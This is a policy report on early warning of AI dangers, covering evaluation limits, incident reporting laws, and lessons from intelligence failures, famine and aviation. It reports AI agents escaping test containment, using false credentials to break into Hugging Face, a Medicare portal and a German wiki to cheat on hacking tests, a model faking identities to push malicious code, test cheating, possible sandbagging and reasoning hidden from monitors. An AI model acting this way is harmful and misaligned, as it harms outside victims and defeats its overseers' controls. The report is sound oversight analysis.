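A government that sets such a trigger should therefore say in advance which measure counts, what the baseline is and how sure it needs to be before acting. "Act if there is at least a 30% chance that progress has doubled" is a better rule than "act if progress has doubled", because nobody can be certain of a doubling until much later. Someone other than the company should decide whether the trigger has been met.

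### Who can check the evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists some of what is missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction mattered, but readers still have to rely on its judgement.

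The company says it withheld the details because they could help other developers go faster. This is a good reason not to publish them, since publication might worsen the danger that METR was measuring, but a weaker reason to keep them from a government that can keep secrets. When a committee of British MPs asked for the full assessment, Anthropic refused in a letter of 4 December, published as White (2026), *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. In the letter, Anthropic broadly accepts METR's conclusions and admits that the redactions make them hard to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, in a letter published under the same title as Byrne (2026).

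METR's access was also limited. It worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and improving its models. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered one team member a job, which they declined, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

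None of this suggests that METR's conclusions are wrong, and Anthropic let it see far more than companies usually show outsiders. But a government institute that depends on invitations, as METR does, could lose access to a company just when the company has something to hide.

### Tests that run out

Good tests quickly lose precision as models improve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes this happening to METR's measure of software tasks, here at a success rate of 50% instead of 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about two years of progress at the 2019 to 2025 pace.

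The estimate became so vague because the model could do nearly everything in the test, which had few very long tasks. Testers had also often guessed how long those tasks would take a person. Measuring this properly takes a lot of expert time, since each attempt at a 40-hour task takes an expert a week. Anthropic has the same problem internally, where its best task-based tests of research ability can no longer measure further improvement, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). An institute needs to start building the next test while the current one still works.

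Testing on a small budget makes models look safer than they are. The British institute limits each task to 2.5 million tokens so that its results stay comparable over time, but it acknowledges that this limit understates what models can do. In July 2026 it warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A hostile state can spend more on an attack than a tester spends on a task. An office could solve this by reporting one result at a fixed budget, to show the trend, and another at the largest budget it can afford, to show the danger.

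### Models that behave differently in tests

A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, or it might cheat and look more capable than it is. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it looked for both by having another AI system read the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote while working. METR concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). It found many cases of cheating with the same check. OpenAI also answered a list of questions meant to establish whether the results could be misleading.

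Both checks needed the company's help. For a report in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models and read their reasoning, though the companies could approve which non-public evidence it published. Reading a model's reasoning is also useful only to the extent that it reflects why the model acted as it did. If future models learn to hide their intentions, or stop reasoning in readable words, testers will lose one of their best ways of noticing that a low score is misleading.

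### From scores to harm

Even accurate test scores are of little use for predicting particular attacks. The Straits Times reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before. Officials could have learned from a time horizon that such attacks were becoming easier, but not which ministry to protect or when.

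Benchmarks can also exaggerate the danger. Naam's comparison with real research tasks suggested that AI succeeds on benchmarks years before it can do comparable practical work, and hacking a practice network is easier than hacking one that its owners are actively defending. A closer measure would be a trial in which some novices get help from AI, others have only ordinary tools, and both groups attempt a safe version of a dangerous task. Such trials are slower and more expensive than automated tests, so an institute might reserve them for models that have already reached a trigger level on the automated tests.

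Tests can cause incidents. During one of the British institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm. The Hugging Face break-in also happened during a test. More realistic tests more closely resemble attacks, so an institute that tests agents needs strong containment. It should also report its own accidents as promptly as it expects companies to report theirs.

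### Yearly reports and monthly figures

International scientific reports are too slow to give early warning. If AI hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, a measurement of it is too low by a factor of 2.4 after six months and nearly 6 after a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February, before most of the events described here, and the United Nations panel also has to gather evidence and agree on a text before it can publish.

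Expert reports are slow because they seek broad agreement. More than 100 experts contributed to the international report, and a conclusion that specialists from many countries accept is harder to dismiss as one company's marketing or one government's agenda. A government that distrusts British or American testers may still listen to a panel that includes its own scientists. The panel can also judge whether a test measures anything important, which a monthly chart cannot show.

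A warning office could use them once a year to choose its indicators and baselines, and use new test results to decide whether a trigger has been reached. It would then be able to explain to a minister why a rising trend is a concern.

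## Who must report AI dangers to governments, and how fast?

Companies that train the largest AI models must report serious incidents to California within 15 days, and to the European Union within days or weeks depending on the harm. From January 2027, they must also report them to New York and Illinois within 72 hours. But most of these duties apply only after somebody has been hurt or something important has broken, and the deadlines start only when the company notices the incident. As a result, no law clearly required OpenAI to report either of the two best-documented incidents of 2026, and no deadline would have started until the company noticed them.

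### Four reporting duties

California's SB 53 was the first of the three state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using the same template, with similar definitions and thresholds. The EU's AI Act is broader.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
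| Who reports | Companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Much the same | Much the same | Companies whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
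| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, under a code of practice |

California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Illinois Senate Democrats described the same exception in their state's bill before the governor signed it. When New York brought its law closer to California's in March, one of the few differences it kept was its deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

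The states call a reportable event a "critical safety incident". According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, New York's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk and any loss of control over a model that results in death or injury. It also covers stealing or altering a model if someone is hurt as a result. Under the state laws, a risk is "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

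The only incident a company must report even if it causes no harm is a model deceiving the company to defeat its controls or monitoring. The company must report this only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois is the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The first audits are due in 2028. A yearly audit cannot give early warning, but the auditor could compare a company's internal incident log with the reports it sent to the state.

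### Europe's duty and its alerts

The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is broader than the American one because the harm does not have to be close to catastrophic.

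A code of practice, which OpenAI and most other leading developers have signed, adds deadlines. Companies have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also gives the Commission a source of warnings that does not depend on the companies. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a company has failed to declare a model powerful enough to fall under the stricter rules. The alert must give reasons. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model and, in the end, order the company to restrict or withdraw it.

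The panel's power to issue alerts is in principle the best early warning power in any of the four laws, because the panel needs only a well-founded suspicion, while a company's duty to report usually begins after the harm. But the experts depend on what they can read or test, and they must ask the Commission to demand anything more. It is unclear whether the panel has ever issued an alert, since the article that creates the power does not require anyone to publish one.

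### The White House accord

The US federal government relies on promises from AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that six companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "police yourselves". They are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

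The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with standards for internal controls and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Better controls might help a company notice its own incidents sooner. But an auditor normally reports to the company that pays for the audit, and none of these measures requires the companies to tell the government when something goes wrong.

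### Ninety-two days in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

- 19 June: The agent, which was supposed to research medical spending, enters the portal and retrieves both public and non-public data.
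- 12 August: By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach. It found the case while looking back over billions of agent runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody notices the email that day.
- 11 September: Staff find it in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
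- 15 September: The agency confirms that the weakness is real.
- 19 September: Nine days after the email, the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told.

The prime minister's office therefore learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, then knew for 29 days before telling Australia. The information took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office from elsewhere in the Australian government.

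OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. The prime minister still complained that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and on 6 October its chief strategy officer admitted to lawmakers that the company had handled the incident badly (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

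On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the risks of AI agents in response to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. At the time, neither the directorate nor OpenAI knew that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system five weeks earlier.

### From late May to 21 July

The Hugging Face case moved faster once the break-in began, but the first signs came much earlier. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

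- Late May: A team at OpenAI sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it should not.
- 5 July: After agents cause an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident. The leaders handling it do not understand the significance of what the other team saw.
- 8 July: OpenAI has repaired the affected system. Hacking tests have resumed, and agents again reach the internet without permission.
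- 11 July: The agents enter Hugging Face's systems and spend the next two days extending their access.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has broken in.
- 19 July: An alert at OpenAI flags suspicious activity on its own network.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI says publicly that the agents were its own.

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it. The authorities heard from the victim several days before the developer knew it was involved. The state laws require developers to report incidents, though California and New York must also give the public a way to do so. A government that wants early warning should make sure that victims know about these channels.

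The delay was avoidable. OpenAI was already using AI to monitor its agents' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Under new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

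The outside investigation did not settle why the warning in May went unheeded, because OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026).

### Would any law have required a report?

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force, and the Medicare breach almost certainly fell outside it. Nobody was hurt, the damage came nowhere near $1 billion, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI to defeat its controls. The breach probably wasn't a serious incident under the EU's Act either, unless the Commission treats unauthorised access to a government website as a serious cybersecurity breach.

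The Hugging Face case is closer to the reporting threshold. The agents defeated OpenAI's controls using false credentials, which a lawyer might call deceptive. They were in an evaluation, but it was designed to test their hacking, not to see whether they would escape. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of AI, so it would struggle to argue that catastrophic risk had not increased. But the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and a company could reasonably argue that hacking a website for the answers falls far short of killing 50 people.

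The EU's AI Act is also hard to apply to this case because its duties concern models placed on the European market, and the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved, so OpenAI might have had to report that model's role.

These are the deadlines that would have applied if both incidents had counted and all the laws had been in force. The EU deadline is the five days that the code of practice sets for a cybersecurity breach.

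| Incident and date of discovery | California | New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare, 12 August | 27 August | 15 August | 17 August |
| Hugging Face, 20 July | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |
| Hugging Face, if late May counts as discovery | 15 June | 3 June | 5 June |

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July came before every deadline in the second row. A stricter time limit would have changed nothing, because the company was quick once it understood what had happened. As the third row shows, if the team's observation in May had counted as a discovery, even California's long deadline would have passed almost four weeks before the break-in. Lawmakers should therefore say whose knowledge counts, because otherwise one team at a company could have a serious warning for weeks before the deadline starts to run.

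In the Medicare case, a 72-hour deadline would have removed at most 26 of the 92 days, and the report would have gone to a US state government instead of Australia's. California's law lets officials pass reports to other state bodies and the federal government but does not mention foreign governments, and neither New York nor Illinois has an obvious reason to protect a website in Canberra. Australia plans to introduce its own AI safety law in 2027. A duty to tell the owner of the affected system, wherever it is, would have helped more than a shorter deadline for telling a state agency.

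### Near misses

The state laws exempt from reporting almost all near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not. This is a serious gap in an early warning system, because near misses are more common than disasters and usually come before them.

Nolan (2026) reported in September that a group of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site in the spring of 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and in much the same way. OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Reuters broke the story. If other companies and governments had known in the spring that AI agents were working together to take over outside websites, Hugging Face might have been better prepared, and governments could have asked OpenAI what it was doing to contain its tests.

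OpenAI said in its defence that no standard for disclosing such incidents existed, which was broadly true. It has since promised to publish a framework for reporting cyberattacks by escaped agents, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). But a company can change a framework it writes for itself.

A legal duty would need a clear threshold, because AI agents make small mistakes constantly and an agency told of every one would receive too many reports to read. The duty could require a report whenever an agent enters somebody else's computer system without permission, even if it does no harm. That would have covered the wiki, Medicare and Hugging Face incidents. It would also have covered those in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), which reports that both companies had recently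 seen models hack into real organisations during routine tests before release.

### Dangers found before release

A company may also discover in its own tests that a model can help someone build a weapon, but nothing has happened yet, so there is no incident to report. The state laws require a large developer to publish a report, including a summary of its risk assessments, when it releases a new model. This rule gives officials no notice of a model that the company keeps for its own use.

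California partly fills the gap. According to the California Legislature's summary of SB 53, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. At the pace the AI Security Institute estimated in February, AI's hacking ability would grow by more than half in that time. The summaries also contain the company's own judgement of the risk, and the dispute over Anthropic's August report showed how far such a judgement can differ from an outsider's.

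The EU requires an earlier but less informative notice. A company must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold for systemic risk, and it may learn this before training ends. The threshold is based on computing power, so officials learn that a powerful model is coming but not what it can do. An office could use the notice to decide which models to test first.

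### Incidents nobody has noticed

The longest part of the Medicare delay was the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach, and it found the breach only because the Hugging Face affair had prompted a wider search. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first statement to say that its models had accessed a few other accounts without permission. It said it had found nothing else as severe, but two weeks later its records included an Australian government system.

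A duty to report incidents can discourage companies from looking for them. A company that searches billions of records will find incidents and have to disclose some of them, while a less careful competitor finds none and looks safer. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring companies to monitor their agents and keep the records, as OpenAI now does for its more capable models. They should also be suspicious of a large developer that never reports anything.

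### What silence costs

Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity gives companies a further reason to keep quiet, and the American fines do little to outweigh it. Suppose a company with $30 billion in annual revenue expects a report to cost it $5 million in legal fees and lost business, and thinks it has a one in five chance of being caught if it stays silent. In California the expected fine is at most $200,000 (0.2 × $1 million), so silence is cheaper. In the EU the maximum fine would be $900 million, so the expected fine is up to $180 million.

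This calculation leaves out the damage to a company's reputation when a hidden incident comes to light, which may matter more than any fine. OpenAI, for example, had to apologise to a whole country. Larger fines work only for incidents that the law clearly covers. In doubtful cases, a company's lawyers will read the law's definition narrowly, because plaintiffs can use a report against the company.

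Confidentiality makes reporting less risky for companies. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so journalists cannot get them through a records request. But the exemption may not keep a report out of a lawsuit, and it does not protect the company from the regulator.

### How aviation persuades pilots to report

Aviation has dealt with the same fear for fifty years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

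The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes. Few trusted it, because it could also take away their licences. In 1976 it handed the work to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a report.
2. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, then look for patterns and send warnings to the industry.
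3. If the FAA later finds that the person broke a rule, it waives the fine or suspension, provided that she reported within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has not committed another violation in the past five years.

The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

Denmark provides the clearest evidence of how legal protection affects reporting. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own errors risked prosecution and exposure in the press, and they filed about 15 reports a year. That year parliament made reporting compulsory and confidential, and protected people from punishment if they reported within 72 hours. The air traffic service received more than 900 reports in the following year.

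The Danish case mainly shows that the authorities had been missing nearly all mistakes before the law changed, since it is very unlikely that controllers suddenly made sixty times as many. The law changed several things at once, so the increase in reports does not show how much was due to the protection and how much to the new duty to report, which carried a penalty. Nor does the increase show that there were fewer crashes.

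An AI version would need some changes. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a competitor could probably guess which one had lost control of an internal prototype. Aviation schemes also protect individuals, who gain little from risking their own lives, whereas a company might gain a great deal by rushing a test and then reporting the result to avoid a penalty. A government could offer the Danish bargain for near misses only. It would promise not to use a promptly filed report to fine the company, but would keep full penalties for concealment, recklessness and incidents that hurt people.

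### Employees who speak up

If a company does not report a danger, a government may have to rely on the company's employees to do so. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or their managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company and update them monthly on its response. Illinois requires similar channels and protections, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

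California's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a dangerous result while working on something else must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report that their employer has broken a rule. Contractors, who do much of the industry's testing, are in an even weaker position.

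In the German wiki case, according to Nolan, OpenAI employees had known about the agents for weeks and said they were pressed to keep quiet, while the company denied that its lawyers had done this. An employee who wanted to tell the state of California would have had to believe that a hijacked wiki pointed to a catastrophe, or that OpenAI had broken the law by not reporting it, and neither was obvious. If lawmakers required companies to report near misses, they would also protect employees who reveal a hidden one, because hiding it would be a violation.

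EU rules give whistleblowers broader protection. Since August 2026 the general directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors, trainees and job applicants as well as employees. They can report to the authorities without telling the company first. They can also go to the press if the authorities fail to act within three months, or immediately if the danger to the public is imminent. But the directive, too, only protects people who report breaches of the law, so an employee worried about a legal but dangerous experiment may have no more protection under it than in California.

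## When do officials act on a warning?

Officials are most likely to act on a warning when they trust the person who gives it and already have a response that is affordable and politically acceptable. An accurate forecast is often not enough. Forecasters warned of the 2011 Somali famine for months before most of the funding arrived. In December 2026, by contrast, US agencies moved quickly against a newly found weakness in encryption, largely because the replacement was ready.

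### Noise, doubt and persuasion

The classic explanation for ignored warnings is that the true signs of danger get lost among false ones. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter developed it in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), her study of the Japanese attack of December 1941. American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages, including one from September 1941 that asked the consulate in Honolulu to report where warships lay in Pearl Harbor. Its purpose seemed obvious after the attack, but Japan had also been asking about ships in other ports, from Manila to Panama. Wohlstetter called the useful signs signals and the rest noise, and argued that Washington had the relevant signals but could not pick them out from the noise.

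The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decisions: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978) that in the best-known intelligence failures, policymakers usually made the worst mistakes, analysts did so less often, and the people who collect information seldom did. He also doubted that reforms would help much, because each creates problems of its own. If agencies warn more readily, officials grow used to warnings and stop reacting. Israel, for example, mobilised at considerable expense in the spring of 1973, when Egypt seemed about to attack. No attack came, and Israel was slower to mobilise that October, when Egypt did attack.

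In *Warning about War* (2020), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto treat warnings of armed conflict as attempts to persuade. An official has to notice the warning, believe it, rank it above other business and decide to act, and it can fail at any of these steps. It is more likely to succeed if the official already knows and trusts the sender, and if it comes with a feasible proposal while there is still time to act. Meyer and his colleagues also caution that many famous "ignored" warnings were vaguer at the time than people remember.

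If Wohlstetter is right, a government should spend its money on better analysis. If Meyer and his colleagues are right, improving the relationship between the warning office and the officials it serves would do more good. If Betts is right, neither will help as much as reformers hope.

### The summer of 2001

The months before the attacks of 11 September 2001 only partly fit Wohlstetter's account. There was noise, and the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks, reported in 2004 that most of the threat reports that summer pointed to targets overseas. But the important clues, about flight schools and about two Al Qaeda operatives in the United States, were held by different officials.

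But the general warning did reach the president. His daily intelligence brief carried more than 40 articles about Osama bin Laden between January and 10 September, including one in August headlined "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". George Tenet, the director of the CIA, later said that the system had been "blinking red". Jen Easterly repeats the phrase in the Oman Observer and argues that institutions discount this kind of evidence because acting before a danger is certain seems costly or alarmist.

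That cannot be the whole explanation, because parts of the government did act. In June the military raised its alert level in the Persian Gulf and sent ships out of port in Bahrain, and the State Department temporarily closed its embassy in Yemen. Embassies and bases had standing procedures for a terrorist threat, so a vague warning was enough for them to act. Agencies inside the United States, by contrast, "did not have direction, and did not have a plan", according to the commission.

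Officials therefore acted on the same warning where they had a plan and did very little where they had none. This supports Meyer's emphasis on feasible action more than the idea that officials simply disbelieved the warning. A domestic plan might still not have stopped the hijackers, because without the details from the flight schools, officials might well have guarded the wrong targets.

### Somalia, 2010 to 2011

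In Somalia the warnings were clear and easy to find. Two specialist services, the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network and a United Nations unit for Somalia, began to warn of trouble in the second half of 2010, when forecasts pointed to poor rains. The rains at the end of the year failed. In March 2011 the American network warned that parts of the region could face famine if the next rains also failed, and those rains were poor too. Aid increased sharply only after the United Nations declared a famine in two areas of southern Somalia on 20 July.

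By then, deaths were close to their peak. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson (2013) estimated that the crisis killed about 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012, roughly half of them children under five.

Wohlstetter's theory explains little of this. The forecasters had a good reputation, the donors paid for their work, and they repeated the warning in bulletins and briefings for almost a year. In *Managing Famine Risk* (2013), Rob Bailey of Chatham House, a London think tank, looked instead at donors' incentives. He argued that a government that pays early risks criticism for wasting money if the rains come, but gets little credit for preventing a famine.

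Acting on the warning was especially hard in Somalia, where the militant group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south, had driven out several aid agencies and might have taxed or stolen food aid. American law made it a crime to give the group material support, so agencies feared prosecution. In early August, about two weeks after the famine declaration, the US government said that it would not prosecute aid groups that acted in good faith. It could have said this in March, which suggests that the obstacle was more political than technical.

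Earlier money could not have saved everyone, because Al-Shabaab kept many agencies out even after the famine declaration. When drought returned in 2016 and 2017, donors paid much sooner, and Somalia avoided another famine. Donors remembered 2011, and agencies could also reach more of the country by then, but nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

### A rule for acting

Deciding whether to act on a warning involves four quantities. Acting is worth the cost when

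p × L × s > C

A government should act on a warning once p is greater than C ÷ (L × s), where p is the probability of the danger, C is the cost of acting, L is the loss if nobody acts, and s is the share of that loss that action would prevent. For example, if the cost is 2, the loss is 100 and action would prevent half of it, the threshold is 2 ÷ (100 × 0.5), or 4%.

A more effective remedy justifies acting on weaker warnings. If the action prevented only a tenth of the loss, the threshold for acting would rise to 20%. If it prevented a hundredth, acting would cost more than it saved even if disaster were certain. Doubling s, the share of the loss prevented, could therefore achieve more than spending years improving the estimate of p, the probability of disaster.

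Waiting for better evidence can be sensible, but only while s, the share of the loss that acting would prevent, stays high. Suppose that food aid would prevent half of the loss if it left today but only a fifth if it left in three months, because many people would have died or sold their animals by then. The threshold for sending it is 4% today but 10% in three months. A donor who waits therefore needs more certainty to justify the same spending, because the aid will prevent less of the loss.

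Early aid to Somalia would very probably have passed this test if measured in money and lives. But donors were worried about other risks, such as prosecution or a scandal over stolen food, and those risks fell on different people from the famine. A more refined forecast would do little to change this. A warning office would do better to ask officials in advance what would stop them from acting, and to have the legal problem solved before the rains fail.

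### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector of a rare danger will mostly raise false alarms. Take a danger that arises in 1% of cases, and an office that detects 90% of the real dangers but also raises the alarm in 5% of harmless cases. In 10,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger follows | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No danger follows | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
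| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. The office wrongly flags only a small share of harmless cases, but there are so many of them that false alarms outnumber correct ones.

These alarms are still well worth having. With the costs above, the government should act when the probability of a loss exceeds 4%. An alarm raises that probability from 1% to 15%, and having no alarm lowers it to about 0.1%, so the government should act only when there is an alarm. Acting on all 585 alarms would cost 1,170 and prevent losses of 4,500. Acting in every case would cost 20,000 and prevent losses of 5,000.

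A minister pays for the response six or seven times for each real danger, and after each false alarm, newspapers can say that she wasted public money. If she stays in her job for only three alarms, there is about a 60% chance that all three will be false. She may then reasonably conclude from her own experience that the office is useless, although it saves almost four times what it costs.

Officials would find it easier to act on warnings if there were fewer false alarms. For half of the alarms to be right, the office would have to cut its error rate in harmless cases from 5% to 0.9% without missing any more real dangers, and it may not be able to do this. A second source of evidence can help more. If another detector of the same quality made its errors independently and also raised the alarm, the probability that the danger is real would rise to about 77%. Officials could therefore make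 cheap preparations after the first alarm and take expensive measures only after the second. But two AI tests, or two forecasting models trained on similar data, will often be wrong together, and the second alarm then adds much less evidence.

### Does crying wolf matter?

Most of the evidence on false alarms comes from weather warnings, and it is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied tornadoes in the United States, where about three-quarters of tornado warnings were false alarms. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, which is a typical difference between areas, went with 12% to 29% more deaths. However, areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the statistics did not capture.

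Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) asked people in the Carolinas about two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier unnecessary evacuations did not seem to put many people off leaving again. Unlike tornadoes, hurricanes give people days to watch the storm and make up their own minds, and residents can see afterwards that it narrowly missed them. A false alarm may damage trust less when people can see the near miss than when they have no explanation.

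Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) tested experimentally how false alarms affect whether people follow advice. Volunteers played officials deciding each night whether to salt the roads, with a penalty if they did not and the roads froze. A slightly lower rate of false alarms made no significant difference to how often they followed the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing led them to follow it more often and improved their decisions.

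None of these studies is about ministers, who see far fewer warnings than the public and have more to lose from each one. The experiment is still the most useful of them to a warning office, because it suggests an easy change, which is to state the probability of an event. An official who hears "there will be an attack" feels misled when nothing happens. If the office had told her that the chance was 15%, she would know that it expected no attack after about six in seven such warnings.

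### Money released on a forecast

Governments can also agree on a trigger for action before a warning arrives, so that they argue about costs and probabilities when nobody is under pressure.

Humanitarian aid offers the best test so far. In 2020 the United Nations' emergency fund had a plan ready for floods on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh, with two forecasts as triggers. Agencies prepared lists and supplies when a forecast about ten days ahead showed a high chance of severe flooding. The fund released the money in July, when a second forecast about five days ahead confirmed the danger. The World Food Programme then sent about $53 by mobile phone to each of more than 23,000 households, mostly before the flood peaked.

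*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), by Ashley Pople, Ruth Hill and colleagues, found that families who received the money were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were eating somewhat better than similar families who had not received it, and they had lost fewer belongings and borrowed less at high interest. The sums were small, so it is impressive that any difference lasted that long.

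The study has two limits. The comparison families had qualified for the money but missed out for administrative reasons, so the groups were similar but not randomly assigned. More importantly, those families received nothing from the scheme, so the study cannot show whether money before a flood does more good than the same money after it, which is the case for forecast-based aid. To test that, researchers would have to pay one group early and another late. The United Nations panel cites evidence from 12 countries that is consistent with the Bangladeshi results, but this evidence is stronger on whether early aid helps at all than on whether it helps more than later aid.

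Floods also suit this method unusually well. The Jamuna floods often, so forecasters can check their models against many past years, and nobody disputes how high the water is. Acting on a wrong forecast is harmless, since it gives poor families $53 that they needed anyway. An AI trigger would seldom have all these advantages.

### Triggers that fail

A badly set trigger can be worse than none, because people rely on it. Malawi had bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, which pays out when a computer model estimates that enough people are affected. In the 2016 drought, more than six million Malawians needed food aid, but the model put the number at around 20,000, so the agency did not pay. The model had assumed that farmers were growing a slower-ripening maize than most of them had planted. The agency corrected the error and paid about $8 million, but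 the money did not arrive until January 2017. *The Wrong Model for Resilience* (2017), by the charity ActionAid, describes the case.

An AI trigger could fail in the same way if, for instance, it depended on a hacking benchmark while the danger came from models that are good at deceiving people. One protection is to let officials act even when the indicator has not reached its trigger level. Letting them do nothing after it has reached that level is more dangerous, because they will want to do so when acting is most expensive.

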